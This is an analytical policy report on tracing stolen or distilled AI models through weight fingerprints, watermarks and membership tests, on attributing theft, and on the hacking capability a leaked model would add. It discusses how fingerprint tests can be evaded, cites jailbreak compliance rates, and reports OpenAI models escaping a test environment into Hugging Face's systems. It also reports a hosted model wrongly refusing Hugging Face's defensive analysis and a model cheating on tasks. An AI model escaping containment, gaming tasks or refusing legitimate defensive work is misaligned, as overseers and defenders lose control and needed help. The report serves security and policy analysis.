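The measurement justifies suspicion but does not prove that Huawei copied the model. The group's analysis disappeared from GitHub, and Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party could rerun it during the dispute. Even a confirmed match would not have shown theft, because Alibaba had published Qwen2.5-14B under a licence that lets others build on it. It would have shown that Huawei misrepresented its work.

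In both disputes, outsiders could at least download the two models and argue about the method. If the original were closed, they would have to rely on the victim's account or on someone the victim allowed to inspect the weights.

### Where the tests fail

Changing a model's architecture defeats the simpler tests, because they need two models with the same shape. More robust tests have worked despite several such changes. Zhu and colleagues worked out which layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model Meta had kept when it cut the model down to 3 billion. They also took each of 32 layers in turn, replaced its main block of units with one twice as wide, and trained the new block from scratch. Their test recognised the model every time. But they replaced only one block at a time, and nobody can test every possible change.

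Deliberate concealment is harder to assess. Bin Adil and Aamir cite attacks that defeated tests researchers had believed robust, and they don't claim their own program would catch a determined opponent. Zhang and Goldstein accept that some alterations might escape their method. But when Zhang and colleagues trained a model specifically to lower its REEF score, they ruined its ability to use language. That is encouraging for victims, but it was only one attempt. A company working with an intelligence service could make many attempts and run the published tests itself before releasing anything.

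The company could not be sure of passing the victim's tests, however. The victim might use an unpublished method, and researchers will keep inventing new ones. Once the company has published the file, it can't change the copies that others have downloaded, so a model that passes every test today could fail one in five years.

Yoon and colleagues also don't guarantee results for models with fewer than a billion parameters, because they have too few weights to give a stable pattern. This would hardly matter for a stolen frontier model, unless the company published only a much smaller version of it.

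Weight tests can't link a student model to its teacher if the student was trained from its own random starting weights. Zhu and colleagues define the two as independent, and Bin Adil and Aamir say this kind of analysis can't detect distillation.

Outsiders also cannot test weights that a company never releases, whether it sells access to the stolen model or uses it only for research. The tests therefore work best on the stolen model itself with some further training, which is the product a company has least reason to publish.

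## Tracing a model trained on outputs, and proving who stole the original

Since comparing weights can't link a student model to its teacher, investigators have to study the student's outputs. They may be able to show that the student was trained on text from the original model, but showing that this text came from a stolen copy is much harder.

### Shared mistakes and wrong names

Shared correct answers are almost no evidence of copying, since any two good models will give Canberra as the capital of Australia. Shared mistakes are better evidence, which is why mapmakers have sometimes added fake streets to catch copyists. If two models cite the same non-existent book, one may have been trained on the other's outputs, or both may have been trained on the same faulty web page.

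A model sometimes gives another model's name as its own. After DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users found that it often identified itself as ChatGPT. DeepSeek might have trained it on ChatGPT's answers, but the name could also have come from the many web pages that quoted ChatGPT by then. A year earlier, users had found that Google's Gemini sometimes identified itself in Chinese as Baidu's chatbot, and Chinese web text is a more likely explanation for that than theft. A company can also delete the other model's name from its training data, so a careful thief would not leave this clue.

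Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, turned such resemblances into a statistical test:

1. Give the suspect and the original many short random prompts that have no obvious continuation.
2. Count how often both choose the same next token.
3. Count how often the suspect agrees with each of several unrelated models, called controls.
4. Check whether the suspect agrees with the original significantly more often than with every control.

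Suppose that, over 1,000 prompts, the suspect agrees with the original 40 percent of the time and with the closest control 30 percent of the time. The standard error of the difference is about 2.1 percentage points, so the gap is 4.7 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 700,000 tries.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models. Between 90 and 95 percent of the matches it reported were correct, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the derived models. The derived models were fine-tuned from their parents' weights, so the results don't show how well the test would recognise a student that started from its own weights. The researchers also assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test, and they warn that models trained separately on similar data can look related.

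Other researchers have tried to detect distillation itself. In *Leave It to the Experts* (2025), the tester trains one copy of an open-weight mixture-of-experts model on the teacher's text and another on the suspect's, then compares which experts the two copies use. This gave the right answer in every test where the teacher and the suspect were both closed, but those tests used only one teacher, DeepSeek's R1, and students built on a small model. The method in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) needs the student's weights but not the teacher's, and can pick the most likely teacher from a list. Even a perfect method would identify only the teacher, not how the company got the teacher's answers.

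### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that training on a model's outputs can leave a trace of that model's preferences, even when the outputs don't mention them. They told a teacher model that it loved owls, had it write lists of numbers, and filtered out anything that wasn't a plain number sequence. A student model trained on those lists named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before training.

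The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. The researchers also proved mathematically that if the two share starting weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. *Asking Back* (2026) describes the channel as operating only between models with the same starting point.

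A Chinese company that trained its own base model on an American model's answers would therefore probably not pick up such traits, so their absence wouldn't show that it hadn't used those answers. Their presence would suggest that the two models share an ancestor, which is closer to evidence of stolen weights. In principle, a victim could test for this even if the suspect company sells access to its model but doesn't publish it. The victim could train its original model on number lists generated by the suspect model and see whether it acquires that model's quirks. This is speculative, and a lot of further training by the suspect company might weaken the effect.

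### Marks in generated text

A developer can also mark its model's text in advance. A language model normally uses a random number to choose among plausible next words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a watermark uses a secret key and the few preceding words to make the choice instead. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can check whether a long text fits the pattern it produces.

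In one common scheme, the key and the preceding tokens select part of the vocabulary, say a quarter, as a "green list". The model then slightly favours green tokens, so marked text contains more of them than the roughly 25 percent found in unmarked text.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a student model can inherit the watermark in its teacher's outputs. They had a Llama 2 model write 100,000 watermarked questions and answers, mixed these with unmarked ones in different proportions, and fine-tuned a model from the earlier Llama family on the mixtures. A tester who had the student's weights could get a p-value below 10⁻⁵ when 5 percent of the fine-tuning text was watermarked, even without knowing which texts the student had seen, while one who could only ask the student questions needed about 10 percent.

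Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, give a simple upper limit for the p-value:

p = e^(−2n(g − γ)²)

Here n is the number of tokens tested, g is the share of them that are green, and γ is the share expected without a mark. If 27 percent of 10,000 tokens are green instead of 25 percent, p is about 0.0003. With 30,000 tokens it is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. A small bias is easy to detect with enough text, but the test is reliable only if the tester removes repeated passages. When Sander and colleagues did not, their test gave average p-values below 10⁻³⁰ for closed models that had never seen marked text.

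Xu and colleagues also designed a mark that students absorb more readily. At the same level of teacher accuracy on school maths problems, it lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) instead rewrote the teacher's reasoning so that students would carry a signature, and reported essentially no false alarms.

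Meta researchers published a more sensitive test in *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, October 2026). They collect text from the suspect, text that the teacher marked with its real key, and text that it marked with each of 999 decoy keys. For each collection, they calculate how training on it would change the weights of a small neutral model. They subtract the kinds of change that ordinary models' text also causes, then rank the keys by how closely the changes from their text match those from the suspect's. If the suspect never learned from the real key's text, that key has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

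They tried this on 1,200 student models with 24 different designs. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the new test detected 79 percent of them when the mark depended on one preceding token, compared with 29 percent for the older method from Sander and colleagues. When the mark depended on three preceding tokens, the new test detected 45 percent and the older one 1.3 percent.

These students had learned from about 1,900 maths solutions, all marked. The new test did no better than chance when at most a tenth of the solutions carried the three-token mark, when the testers asked maths-trained students to chat, or when the students had trained further on unmarked reasoning. A company that mixes a rival's answers into much larger datasets could therefore escape this test without trying to. But if it publishes the student's weights, the victim can use the more sensitive tests that need them.

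### Why a stolen copy may leave no marks

Anthropic's description implies that its mark comes from the software that chooses the words, not from the weights. A thief who runs the weights with ordinary random numbers would then get unmarked text. A thief who also stole the marking software could turn it off. The marks designed by Xu, Ma and their colleagues also depend on what the developer does when it answers a customer.

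Finding Anthropic's mark in a Chinese model would therefore suggest that the model was trained on text from Anthropic's service. This would support a complaint about distillation but weaken an accusation that the text came from stolen weights.

The absence of a watermark is weak evidence of how a company got its data. Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, after the exchanges from May to July that it attributes to Alibaba. By November it had extended marking to many older models, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. OpenAI did not list text among the formats it marked in mid-August, according to Search Engine Journal's *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship*. Code usually carries a weaker mark because it allows fewer choices of wording, and programming is one of the skills that Chinese companies have allegedly tried hardest to copy.

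A developer could instead train the model's weights to produce marked text, as earlier research cited by Sander and colleagues did with open-weight models. A stolen copy would then mark its text too, at least until further training removed the behavior. No leading developer seems to have said that it protects a closed model this way.

### Looking for particular training texts

Another approach is a membership inference test, which checks whether the student trained on a particular text. It relies on the fact that models tend to give higher probabilities to text they have seen. According to Sander and colleagues, such tests can give overwhelming evidence of distillation without a watermark, but only if the tester has the exact training text and the student's weights. Xu and colleagues note that most of these tests do little better than chance on the huge datasets used in early training.

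If a company queried a developer's service, the developer may have the exact text of the answers, because it can keep records of them. It has no record of what a thief's private copy wrote, so membership tests are much better at proving distillation through the service than at proving the use of stolen weights.

### Three routes to the same resemblance

A model can resemble another because its developer used stolen weights, queried the other model's public service, or collected AI-written text from the web. The table gives a rough judgement of what evidence each route would leave.

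| What investigators find | Stolen copy | Public service | Text from the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared phrasing and mistakes | Likely | Likely | Possible |
| The original's name | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| The provider's mark | Unlikely | Likely, if it marked enough of the text | Possible, but probably faint |
| Answers that match the provider's records | Unlikely | Likely | Only if customers posted them |
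| Habits of a model that outsiders could not use | Likely | No | Unlikely |

If stolen weights and public queries are equally likely to produce a resemblance between two models, finding that resemblance doesn't help show which was used. Querying would usually be the more likely explanation, because American companies have reported large querying campaigns and nobody has confirmed a theft of frontier weights.

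Records from the service can help developers trace these campaigns. CNAS lists four kinds of evidence they use: what the customer asks for, who pays, where the traffic comes from, and how it changes over time. But the people running a campaign may spread their questions across several cloud companies, and Amazon, for example, promises not to share customers' inputs and outputs with model developers. So a developer that finds no suspicious traffic can't conclude that somebody stole its weights.

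Even resemblance to an unreleased model would not prove that its weights were stolen, because testers and early customers may have had access to the model. The probabilities a teacher assigns to possible next words might also help, since customers rarely see them in full. If a student closely reproduced how the teacher ranks words it almost never uses, the student's developer may have had the full probabilities, and so perhaps the weights. Researchers would first need to measure how often unrelated models agree on such rankings.

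### How Mistral confirmed the Miqu leak

The Miqu leak shows how quickly a developer can settle where a model came from when outsiders can only suspect. Around 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a language model on Hugging Face. VentureBeat reported that it used the same prompt format as Mistral's models and came close to GPT-4 on one benchmark. Some users guessed that the name meant "Mistral quantized", which would mean a Mistral model whose weights were stored less precisely so that it could run on cheaper machines. Others thought Mistral might have leaked it deliberately.

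Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model. He said the copy carried a watermark, but neither VentureBeat nor The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* explained what kind. Mistral apparently did not plan to have the model removed, and Mensch joked that the person who posted it might consider giving credit.

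This was an easy case because the leaker had posted the model itself, barely disguised, and Mistral had given copies to only some customers. The model was also old, so admitting the leak did Mistral little harm. A developer that had lost its best model to an intelligence service would have more reason to keep quiet, and might not know how the file got out.

### Four claims that need different evidence

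Accusing a company of knowingly publishing a model made from weights that a state stole involves four claims:

- The published model descends from the original.
- Somebody stole the original.
- A particular state was responsible.
- The company knew.

The victim is best placed to prove that a model derives from its own, because it has the original weights. If another company has published the stolen model after some further training, comparing the two sets of weights can give very strong evidence. The evidence is usually weaker if that company instead trained a new model on the stolen model's outputs.

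Descent from the original model doesn't prove theft, since a company may have a licence or, as with Miqu, a customer's employee may have leaked the file. The best evidence of theft would be records of an intrusion or an unusual transfer, a copy on a suspect's computer, or a confession. The victim holds most of the records, but a skilled intruder may have erased them, and an insider who was allowed to open the file might leave nothing unusual in them.

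To identify the state behind a theft, investigators compare the servers, software and methods used in the break-in with those from earlier ones. Security companies can do some of this, while intelligence agencies may also have intercepted messages or human sources. Hackers can plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained signs pointing to North Korea, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Finding the model at a Chinese company would not prove state involvement either, because an employee or criminal could have sold the company the file.

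What the company knew is usually the hardest thing to establish from outside. Investigators would need internal messages, payment records or a witness, and even these might show only that a few people knew. A company may also have trained its model on another developer's open-weight model without knowing that the developer had used stolen material. A lack of evidence about what Linwei Ding knew or intended also undid his espionage convictions.

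An accusation can be weak overall even if each part seems fairly likely. Suppose investigators are 99 percent sure of descent, 90 percent sure of theft if descent is true, 70 percent sure of the state if theft is true, and 60 percent sure that the company knew if all the rest is true. The probability that the whole accusation is correct is:

0.99 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.60 ≈ 37 percent

### How much proof a government needs

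American prosecutors must prove each element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, while a plaintiff in a civil case usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. The Commerce Department needs even less evidence to put a company on the Entity List. Just Security quotes the test as "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a company's activities threaten American interests. The department could therefore act on evidence too weak to convict anyone, as it did against Fujian Jinhua.

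Whether the company used stolen weights or only queried the service also matters legally. Just Security considers it an open question whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets, so it advises against relying first on the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act to punish distillation. A closed model's secret weights fit the usual idea of a trade secret much better. A government that wanted to use the Act would therefore have a stronger case if it could show that someone had stolen the weights.

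### What the victim reveals by publishing its comparison

Outsiders would want to check the victim's comparison themselves, but the victim could not let them without revealing some of its secrets. Publishing the original weights would give everyone the model that was stolen. Even partial results could reveal the model's size, vocabulary or arrangement of layers. If the evidence depended on a watermark, publishing the key would let others forge the mark or check that they had removed it.

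Publishing the method would also help the next thief avoid detection. The victim would have to admit that its security had failed, which could worry customers and investors. If the victim published only the result, the accused company could reply that the claim came from a competitor and that nobody could check it.

An independent auditor could examine both models in a secure place and publish only the conclusion. Chang and colleagues' method allows this because an authorised third party can run it. Anthropic offers regulators, law enforcement and independent researchers limited access to its watermark detector, but that detector checks texts and does not test whether a model has learned from them. An auditor chosen by an American company might not convince China, so both sides would probably have to accept the auditor before a dispute began.

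The auditor would also need to know that the victim's model was older than the suspect model. Otherwise a dishonest developer could download a rival's model, alter it slightly and claim to have made it first. The victim could avoid this suspicion by publishing a hash of its weights, a short code calculated from the file, when it finishes training. The hash reveals practically nothing about the weights, but nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash. The victim should also publish a hash of its watermark key before it sees the suspect's text. If it chose the key afterward, it could try 1,000 keys on that text and present whichever ranked first.

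A zero-knowledge proof might replace some of the auditor's work. It lets someone prove the result of a calculation on secret data without showing the data. The developer could prove that a file with the published hash closely matches the suspect model while keeping the file private. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang produced such a proof for a full run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Frontier models are much larger, but comparing samples of their weights takes far less calculation than running the models. Cryptography could prove only descent and the date of the original, not who took the file or what the company knew.

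### Why the best evidence may stay secret

An intelligence agency that knows a state stole a model would face the disclosure dilemma that Carnegie and Carson describe, because it could lose its source by publishing the evidence. After the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, for example, the FBI blamed North Korea and described some technical similarities with earlier attacks, but said it had to withhold other evidence to protect its sources and methods. Some security researchers doubted the accusation. A month later the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had been inside North Korean networks for years. American prosecutors published a much fuller case in 2018, when they charged a North Korean programmer.

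A government could similarly accuse a state of stealing weights years before it was willing to explain how it knew. It might share the evidence privately with allies whose companies use the suspect model. In an American criminal trial, prosecutors can ask the judge to replace secret documents with summaries, but the defendant must still be able to mount a defense. If the judge finds the summaries inadequate, the government may have to choose between revealing the evidence and dropping the charge. The government can usually avoid this choice by imposing sanctions instead, so a company could lose access to American banks without the public seeing the strongest evidence against it.

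## What a published version would add to what the public can already use

The public already has free open-weight models, and these will keep improving. If a company published a version of a stolen model, the release would matter only to the extent that it gave the public an ability sooner than those models would have.

### Counting the months gained

A simple sum gives the size of that head start:

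months gained = h + g − d

Suppose the stolen model is h months ahead of the best publicly available closed models at the time of the theft, and open-weight models trail those closed models by g months. Without the theft, publicly available closed models would match the stolen model after h months, and open-weight models would match it after h + g months. If the stolen model is published d months after the theft, the public gets an open-weight model with its abilities h + g − d months sooner. If that number is negative, open-weight models have already caught up, so the gain is zero.

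Suppose a thief takes an unreleased model four months ahead of anything on sale, open models trail those on sale by four months, and a company publishes the stolen model three months after the theft. The public gains 4 + 4 − 3 = 5 months. If the thief instead takes a model already on sale and the company publishes it six months later, the result is 0 + 4 − 6 = −2 months, so the public gains nothing.

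These examples assume that the published model is as good as the stolen one. A smaller student model, which a company would be much more likely to publish, would lack some of the teacher's ability. If the difference were equal to three months of progress, the gain in the first example would fall from five months to two.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models generally lag closed ones by about four months. The true lag may be longer. Gradient's *Open vs closed model gap revisited* cites footnotes in which Epoch reports that open-weight models do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to improve scores on public tests.

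The most detailed estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from that February. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours to get through. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

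An estimate of this kind measures how long open models took to match older closed ones. AISI cautions that the estimate can't predict how soon they will match the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April. Z.ai's next release, GLM-5.3, suggests that the lag hasn't grown much. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) estimated that the model, released in August, was around four months behind leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

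A study by Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, seems to show a smaller gap. Wired reported it in November, and Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes the design. Models attacked two simulated company infrastructures. In one they had to enter a corporate network through a public website, and in the harder one they had to break into one company to reach another. A restricted version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol met about 81 percent of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73 percent. In the harder scenario, GPT-6 Sol scored 27 out of 31 and DeepSeek scored 21. If the overall figures are plain averages of the two scenarios, DeepSeek did slightly better in the easier one, with about 78 percent to GPT-6 Sol's 75.

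The Vals study compares scores, so it doesn't give a value for g in months, and GPT-6 Sol isn't OpenAI's strongest model. The same caution applies to a test in Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws that an Israeli security company had planted in web applications, more than any of five closed models, but GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model with a published cost in that test, was already old by then.

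The gap is wider on the hardest tasks. American and British government testers gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. NIST reports that Kimi K3, then the best open-weight model at this task, never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws. So g may be close to zero for routine hacking, four to seven months for a broad range of tasks, and longer for the hardest ones. If g is seven months, the public would gain eight months in the first example above and one month in the second.

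### Abilities that developers hold back

The value of h may be largest for models that developers withhold because they are dangerous. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* that OpenAI had delayed its Astra model after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

Even when a model is already on sale, h can be above zero. If the developer blocks requests for hacking help, paying customers don't get that ability, but a published copy with the blocks removed could offer it. For hacking or biology, h should therefore count the months until the public can buy the ability itself.

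AISI's newest test gives an idea of what such a copy could do. AISI built a hardened company network without planting a route in, and gave the models a goal without telling them how to reach it. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the protected part of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15 hours and cost $168. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, as someone with the weights could do. But nobody was defending the network, AISI had switched off an important Windows protection, and a badly configured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended.

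The case of Mythos suggests that even a withheld ability may not stay exclusive for long. The Straits Times reported that, according to Anthropic in September, GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks in 12 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for Mythos. Selected companies received Mythos Preview in April. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and published its weights about two weeks later. If Anthropic's comparison used that version of Mythos, h + g was less than five months on this measure, and a copy stolen in April and published in July would have given the public this ability about two months sooner. Other tests show a larger gap. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios, whereas GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment that was not identical.

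Governments can also take a model off the market. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in June the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. If a stolen copy had been online, it would have been the only one the public could use.

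The lag in biology is much less certain, since AISI warns that its results apply only to hacking. A stolen model might also add more in biology than in hacking, because developers of closed models have less reason to filter dangerous material out of their training data. Getting a model a few months earlier could also do more harm, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than fixing a software flaw, which a company can sometimes do in days.

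### Who could run it

A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, takes up about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter:

2.8 × 10¹² parameters × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes

The weights alone would fill the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips, at 80 gigabytes each. Three servers with eight chips each would hold the model and leave some room for the text it was working on. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, renting the servers would cost $72 an hour. A criminal gang could afford that for a day's work, and a company or university could afford it for longer, but few individuals would keep the model running.

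Most people use a model of this size through a hosting company. A host can watch for abuse, and would probably stop offering a model that an American developer had identified as stolen. The model would then be available mainly to people who could run it on machines they owned or rented.

Smaller models reach far more people, but a small version of a stolen model would face strong competition from free models. Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks* gives results for Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model from the American developer Thinking Machines. Its 26 billion parameters would take about 13 gigabytes at 4 bits each, and it can run on a Mac laptop. It scored 74.58 percent on Vals' test of cybersecurity skills, level with Claude Opus 5.5. On Vals' broader index it scored 46 percent and Opus 5.5 scored 70 percent, so the cybersecurity tie is little evidence of equal general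 ability. Still, a laptop-sized model distilled from a stolen one would give attackers something new only if it were better at hacking than Inkling.

### Weak safeguards and actual misuse

Refusals by today's open-weight models hardly slow down anyone who wants help with an attack. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied when asked again a few times. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 helped develop exploits without resistance.

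Some of this weakness comes from developers' choices. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* describes how American government testers tried publicly known tricks for getting around refusals in October 2025. DeepSeek's models complied with 95 to 100 percent of the harmful requests, and American models with 5 to 12 percent. The American models included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is also open-weight. A stolen American model might therefore resist casual misuse better than a Chinese open model, at least until somebody retrained it and shared the result.

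Within about a week of GLM-5.2's release, criminal hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help them, Jason Baker of the American security company GuidePoint told Axios (the report also appears as GuidePoint Security's *China's new open source model accelerates AI hacking threat*). He also said that much of the AI-written malware seen so far isn't very good. The hacking in 14 countries with a DeepSeek model is evidence that open models help with real attacks, but it doesn't show that the attackers needed the newest model.

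Many attackers probably don't need a better model than the public can already use. Lawfare describes a hacker who gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 vague instructions and let them find weak points, write attack code and collect the data. The article argues that he could now do the same with Qwen 3.6 on his own computer, since everyday hacking no longer requires a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-run campaigns observed so far relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. If attackers can already get in that way, a model that is five months more advanced won't change much for them.

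This argument is strong for ordinary crime but weaker for well-defended targets. Woodward and Rogoyski wrote that AI did not yet give attackers access where security was sound. Despite its shortcomings, AISI's hardened network is a partial counterexample, because the older model failed there and both newer ones succeeded. The extra months would matter most to an attacker whose targets had already fixed the easy flaws.

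### What defenders would gain

Defenders can also download a published model, and some have needed to. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, Hugging Face asked an American closed model to analyse the intrusion, but the model mistook the request for hacking and refused. Hugging Face then did the analysis with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. In its report, which Willison quotes, the company complained that the attacker had faced no usage policy while its own investigation was "blocked by the guardrails of the hosted models we first tried". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argues that a ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face without this defence.

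The episode is a good argument for having capable open models, but a lawfully published one was enough. Weeks later, Axios reported, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 that refused fewer security requests. A stolen model would mainly help those outside such programmes, including small organizations and foreign companies that American developers exclude.

A published version would also shorten the head start that those programmes give defenders. A social media post reproduced by Mediafax summarizes a study of 13 large American companies that received Mythos Preview. After they received it, the number of security flaws they disclosed rose by about 120 percent, or roughly 36 per company each month, relative to 267 Chinese technology firms. Relative to 26 large companies outside China, the rise was only about 40 percent. Anthropic chose the companies that received the model, which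 may also explain part of the difference. But even if only the lower figure is right, a few months of exclusive access let defenders find many flaws that attackers might otherwise have found first.

### A mathematical model of who gains

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the choice facing a laboratory whose AI system could help both attackers and defenders. The laboratory can control access, give selected defenders a head start before publication, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with few restrictions. If it restricts access, other people look for a substitute, for instance by stealing weights, distilling a model or waiting for a rival's release. Each group finds one at a constant rate of λ per year, so the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Immediate publication would have helped only those still without a substitute, and its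 expected benefit to the group at that date is:

gain = q × e^(−λt)

Commey's baseline rates for finding a substitute for the AI system are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, which correspond to average waits of about 13 and 17 months. If attackers do find substitutes sooner, restricting the system delays defenders more than attackers, and publishing it helps defenders more if it is equally useful to both groups.

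Over a few months, though, that difference is small. Five months after publication, defenders would be 75 percentage points more likely to have the ability than under restriction, and sophisticated attackers 67 points more likely. Opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other way to get it, would be nearly 100 points more likely. If having the ability let each group of attackers do as much harm as it let defenders do good, the added harm would be more than twice the added good. Commey doesn't claim that publication is generally better. Each of the four policies comes out best under some assumptions, and how often depends heavily on the ranges he allows for the inputs.

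Several of these assumptions fit a stolen model badly. The laboratory no longer chooses when to publish, and one sophisticated adversary, the state that stole the weights, already has them. Commey also treats the groups' searches as independent, but an ordinary open-weight release reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. With h and g both at four months, such a release would come after eight months, sooner than either group's average wait in his baseline. Restriction would then favour attackers for less time. The baseline also assumes that everyone can use a published model immediately, although Commey considers delays separately. If a model needs three servers, a well-funded gang could probably run it before a small hospital could.

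His treatment of the head start is more useful for a theft. Selected defenders benefit from it only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the model becomes public. Under his assumptions, the chance of this is:

P = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ is the attackers' rate, and τ is the length of the head start in years. Suppose defenders need six months on average (μ = 2) and attackers search at the baseline rate. With a planned one-year head start, a defender has a 64 percent chance of finishing in time. If someone publishes a stolen copy after three months, the chance falls to 35 percent.
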